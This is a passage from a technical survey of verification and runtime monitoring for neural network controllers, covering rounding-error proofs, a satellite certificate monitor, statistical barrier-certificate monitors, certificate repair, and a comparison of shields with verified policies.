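Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend VerSAILLE, the method from the aircraft study, to cover such errors over unlimited time. They first prove that the system stays safe even if the network's output is off by up to δ. A second program then generates code for the network whose rounding error is provably at most δ. The bound δ can also allow for inaccurate sensors or motors.

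For a cruise control network with continuous acceleration, verification took 9.3 minutes instead of 2. The two aircraft networks that had passed in exact arithmetic passed again, in 27 and 19 minutes instead of 19 and 16. Generating the code took between 1.5 and 2 hours per network. An aircraft network picks from a list of advisories, so a tiny error can change its choice when two scores are nearly equal. The proof doesn't rule out such changes, but shows the network's choice is safe either way.

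A large δ can also make the controller faster. A simple robot controller that could tolerate errors of 0.25 was able to use numbers of at most 17 bits instead of 32, which reduced its computing time from 68 to 30 processor cycles.

### A satellite that checks its certificate on the way

Sometimes there is no proof because the verifier never finished. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, move part of the verification to runtime, where it has to cover only the states the system is about to reach. In their case study, one satellite approaches another and has to stay within its line of sight. Six numbers give the relative position and velocity, and the controller sets the thrust along three axes every 0.1 seconds.

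A neural network B serves as the certificate. It is a barrier function, so the certified region ends where B = 0. Verifying its conditions everywhere is expensive. A grid with 100 points along each of six axes has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs only about 100. Nobody knows the path in advance, but the physics and the limits on thrust restrict where the satellite can go in the next few seconds. At each observation, the monitor does the following:

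1. It computes a set that contains every state the satellite could reach within a chosen time, whatever thrust the controller picks. This set widens with time, like a cone.
2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the satellite is safe for that time and the check ends.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches along the line from the current state to an unsafe one until it finds a point where B = 0.
4. The monitor takes the linear piece of the ReLU network B around this point and checks the certificate's conditions there, which are now simple inequalities.
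5. It moves on to neighbouring pieces, in which exactly one unit has switched, until it has checked the part of the edge that lies within the cone.
6. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The check itself takes time, so the monitor has to look further ahead than the fail-safe needs. Let h be the time the fail-safe needs and ε the time between observations. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor warns early enough if it looks ahead by

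> h + 2ε

and finishes each check within ε. The result of one check may arrive almost ε after the observation, and the system then relies on it for up to another ε, until the next result. Even at that point, the checked period still extends h into the future. If the fail-safe needs 5 seconds, this monitor has to look 5.2 seconds ahead.

They tried four certificates of different sizes on 323 runs from random starting states, and compared the monitor with an offline verifier:

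| Layers × units | Offline result | Runs with a warning, 4 s ahead | 12 s ahead | 20 s ahead | Average time per step, 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 × 8 | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 × 16 | none after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 | 4.0–7.8 ms |
| 16 × 16 | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 68 | 181 | 4.4–8.9 ms |

In the last two rows, the higher time is for runs with a warning. The monitor raised no false alarms about the two valid certificates and found faults in the one the offline verifier couldn't decide.

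With the largest certificate, the number of runs with a warning rose from 5 to 181 as the monitor looked further ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite *could* go, and the satellite could reach more such places over a longer period. An invalid certificate may still be good enough for most runs if the fail-safe acts quickly, but a slow fail-safe needs earlier warnings and would interrupt more than half of the runs.

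The average time per step stayed below 16 milliseconds in all the experiments, well within the 100 available. But the theorem requires *every* check to finish in time, which an average can't establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the cone touches many pieces. A late result would also do the most harm there, since the satellite may already be too close to the edge for the fail-safe to work.

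It is also unclear how much a successful check reveals about the controller. The certificate's conditions refer to the thrust the controller chooses, but the monitor has only the limits on that thrust. If the check tests whether *some* permitted thrust would keep B from falling, the usual requirement for a control barrier function, then a pass shows that a safe thrust exists, not that the controller will choose it.

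The monitor also relies on the physical model. If a thruster pushes harder than its stated limit, the satellite can leave the cone, and the monitor will have checked the wrong states.

### When the physics or the obstacles change

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test certificates for systems with random disturbances, without any physical model. Here B is at least 1 in unsafe states, and its average must never rise from one step to the next. If this holds, a run that starts at B = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe.

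Their monitor treats the certificate like a game that is supposed to be fair. It starts with a score of 1 and bets at each step that B will rise:

> new score = score · (1 + λ · change in B)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets from recent changes in B. If the certificate is valid, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run. The monitor uses only observed states, so it can detect that the real physics differ from the model. On a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, it took 0.43 milliseconds per step, including the evaluation of B, and reduced the number of unsafe runs when an alarm triggered an intervention.

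But the monitor tests the certificate and doesn't predict accidents. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and climbs steadily to 1, where the robot is unsafe. The monitor limits λ to 1/B to keep the score from becoming negative, so this climb multiplies the score by at most 10, and the robot becomes unsafe before any alarm. The statistics are still correct, because one failure doesn't refute a certificate that permits failure in 10% of runs. Preventing the failure would still require a shield that checks each action.

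A certificate can also become outdated when someone puts a new obstacle in the robot's way. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the certificate only in a box around the obstacle. They first adjust the certificate, then the policy if necessary, and retrain both as a last resort. Outside the box, the original policy and certificate stay in use. They must also prove that the two certificates are compatible wherever the robot may enter or leave the box, because even if each is valid alone, crossing the boundary could take the robot from a safe state to an unsafe one.

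The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles tested and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything failed in most cases, and the repair was 17.3 times faster where retraining succeeded. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Lv and colleagues argue for a repair when an obstacle is permanent, because a shield would have to intervene every time the robot came past, and for a shield when the obstacle will soon disappear. The robot still needs a shield or a safe place to stop until the repair is finished, and its sensors have to detect the obstacle first.

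### What shields and proofs each have to assume

A shield checks the command that the processor actually computed, so it doesn't matter to the shield how the network arrived at it. But the shield's rule comes from a model of the physics, its inputs come from sensors, and somebody had to decide what counts as unsafe. A policy proof needs all of these as well. The table compares a verified policy running alone with a policy whose shield checks every step:

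| Fault | Verified policy alone | Policy with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding makes the network choose an unsafe action | unsafe | the shield blocks the action |
| The verifier has a bug, or an engineer installs the wrong network | possibly unsafe | the shield blocks unsafe actions |
| The run starts outside the certified region | possibly unsafe | safe if a safe action is still available |
| The brakes are weaker than the model assumes | possibly unsafe | possibly unsafe |
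| The sensors miss an obstacle | possibly unsafe | possibly unsafe |
| The specification leaves out a hazard | possibly unsafe | possibly unsafe |
| The shield has a bug or responds too late | not affected | possibly unsafe |

The car in front of the wall shows why the source of an error matters. With the policy v = −0.5p, the proof guarantees that the car never reaches the wall. If an error adds 0.01 metres per second towards the wall, a car that starts 1 metre away moves to 0.49, 0.235, 0.108, 0.044 and 0.012 metres from the wall, and the next step takes it through the wall to −0.004 metres.

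If the error comes from the network's arithmetic, the shield receives the faulty command. At 0.012 metres, it calculates that the next position would be −0.004 metres, rejects the command and makes the car stand still. If the error comes from the motor, the shield receives the correct command, calculates a next position of 0.006 metres and allows it. The car then goes through the wall. Even an order to stand still would only delay this, because the motor would keep pushing the car forward by a centimetre every second.

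The rule can account for the error by allowing an action only if p + v is greater than 0.01. The car must also be able to reverse, or it would eventually have no allowed action left. Teuber and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a control envelope for cruise control that an earlier study had proved safe. The envelope relied on the car braking at exactly the maximum rate, so a slightly weaker command could cause a crash. A shield built from that envelope would have had the same flaw. Teuber and colleagues corrected the envelope and proved the new version safe.

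A shield must also allow for rounding in its own calculations, but this is much easier than for a network. The formula for the highway car needs a few multiplications, while the first network for that car needs more than 65,000. VeriPhy already allows for rounding, and its verified compiler guards against programming errors. Without such precautions, adding a shield to a verified policy could make the system less safe, because a faulty shield could replace a safe action with an unsafe one.

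A shield that runs only outside the certified region doesn't protect against rounding errors inside it. Murray lists Marabou, α,β-CROWN and nnenum among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, and Marabou certified the regions for the Particle World robots. Designers can guard against rounding by certifying only states where the safe action scores clearly higher than any unsafe one. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.001, a lead of more than 0.002 is enough. The certified region then loses a thin strip of states where a safe and an unsafe action have nearly equal scores, and the shield has to cover that strip.
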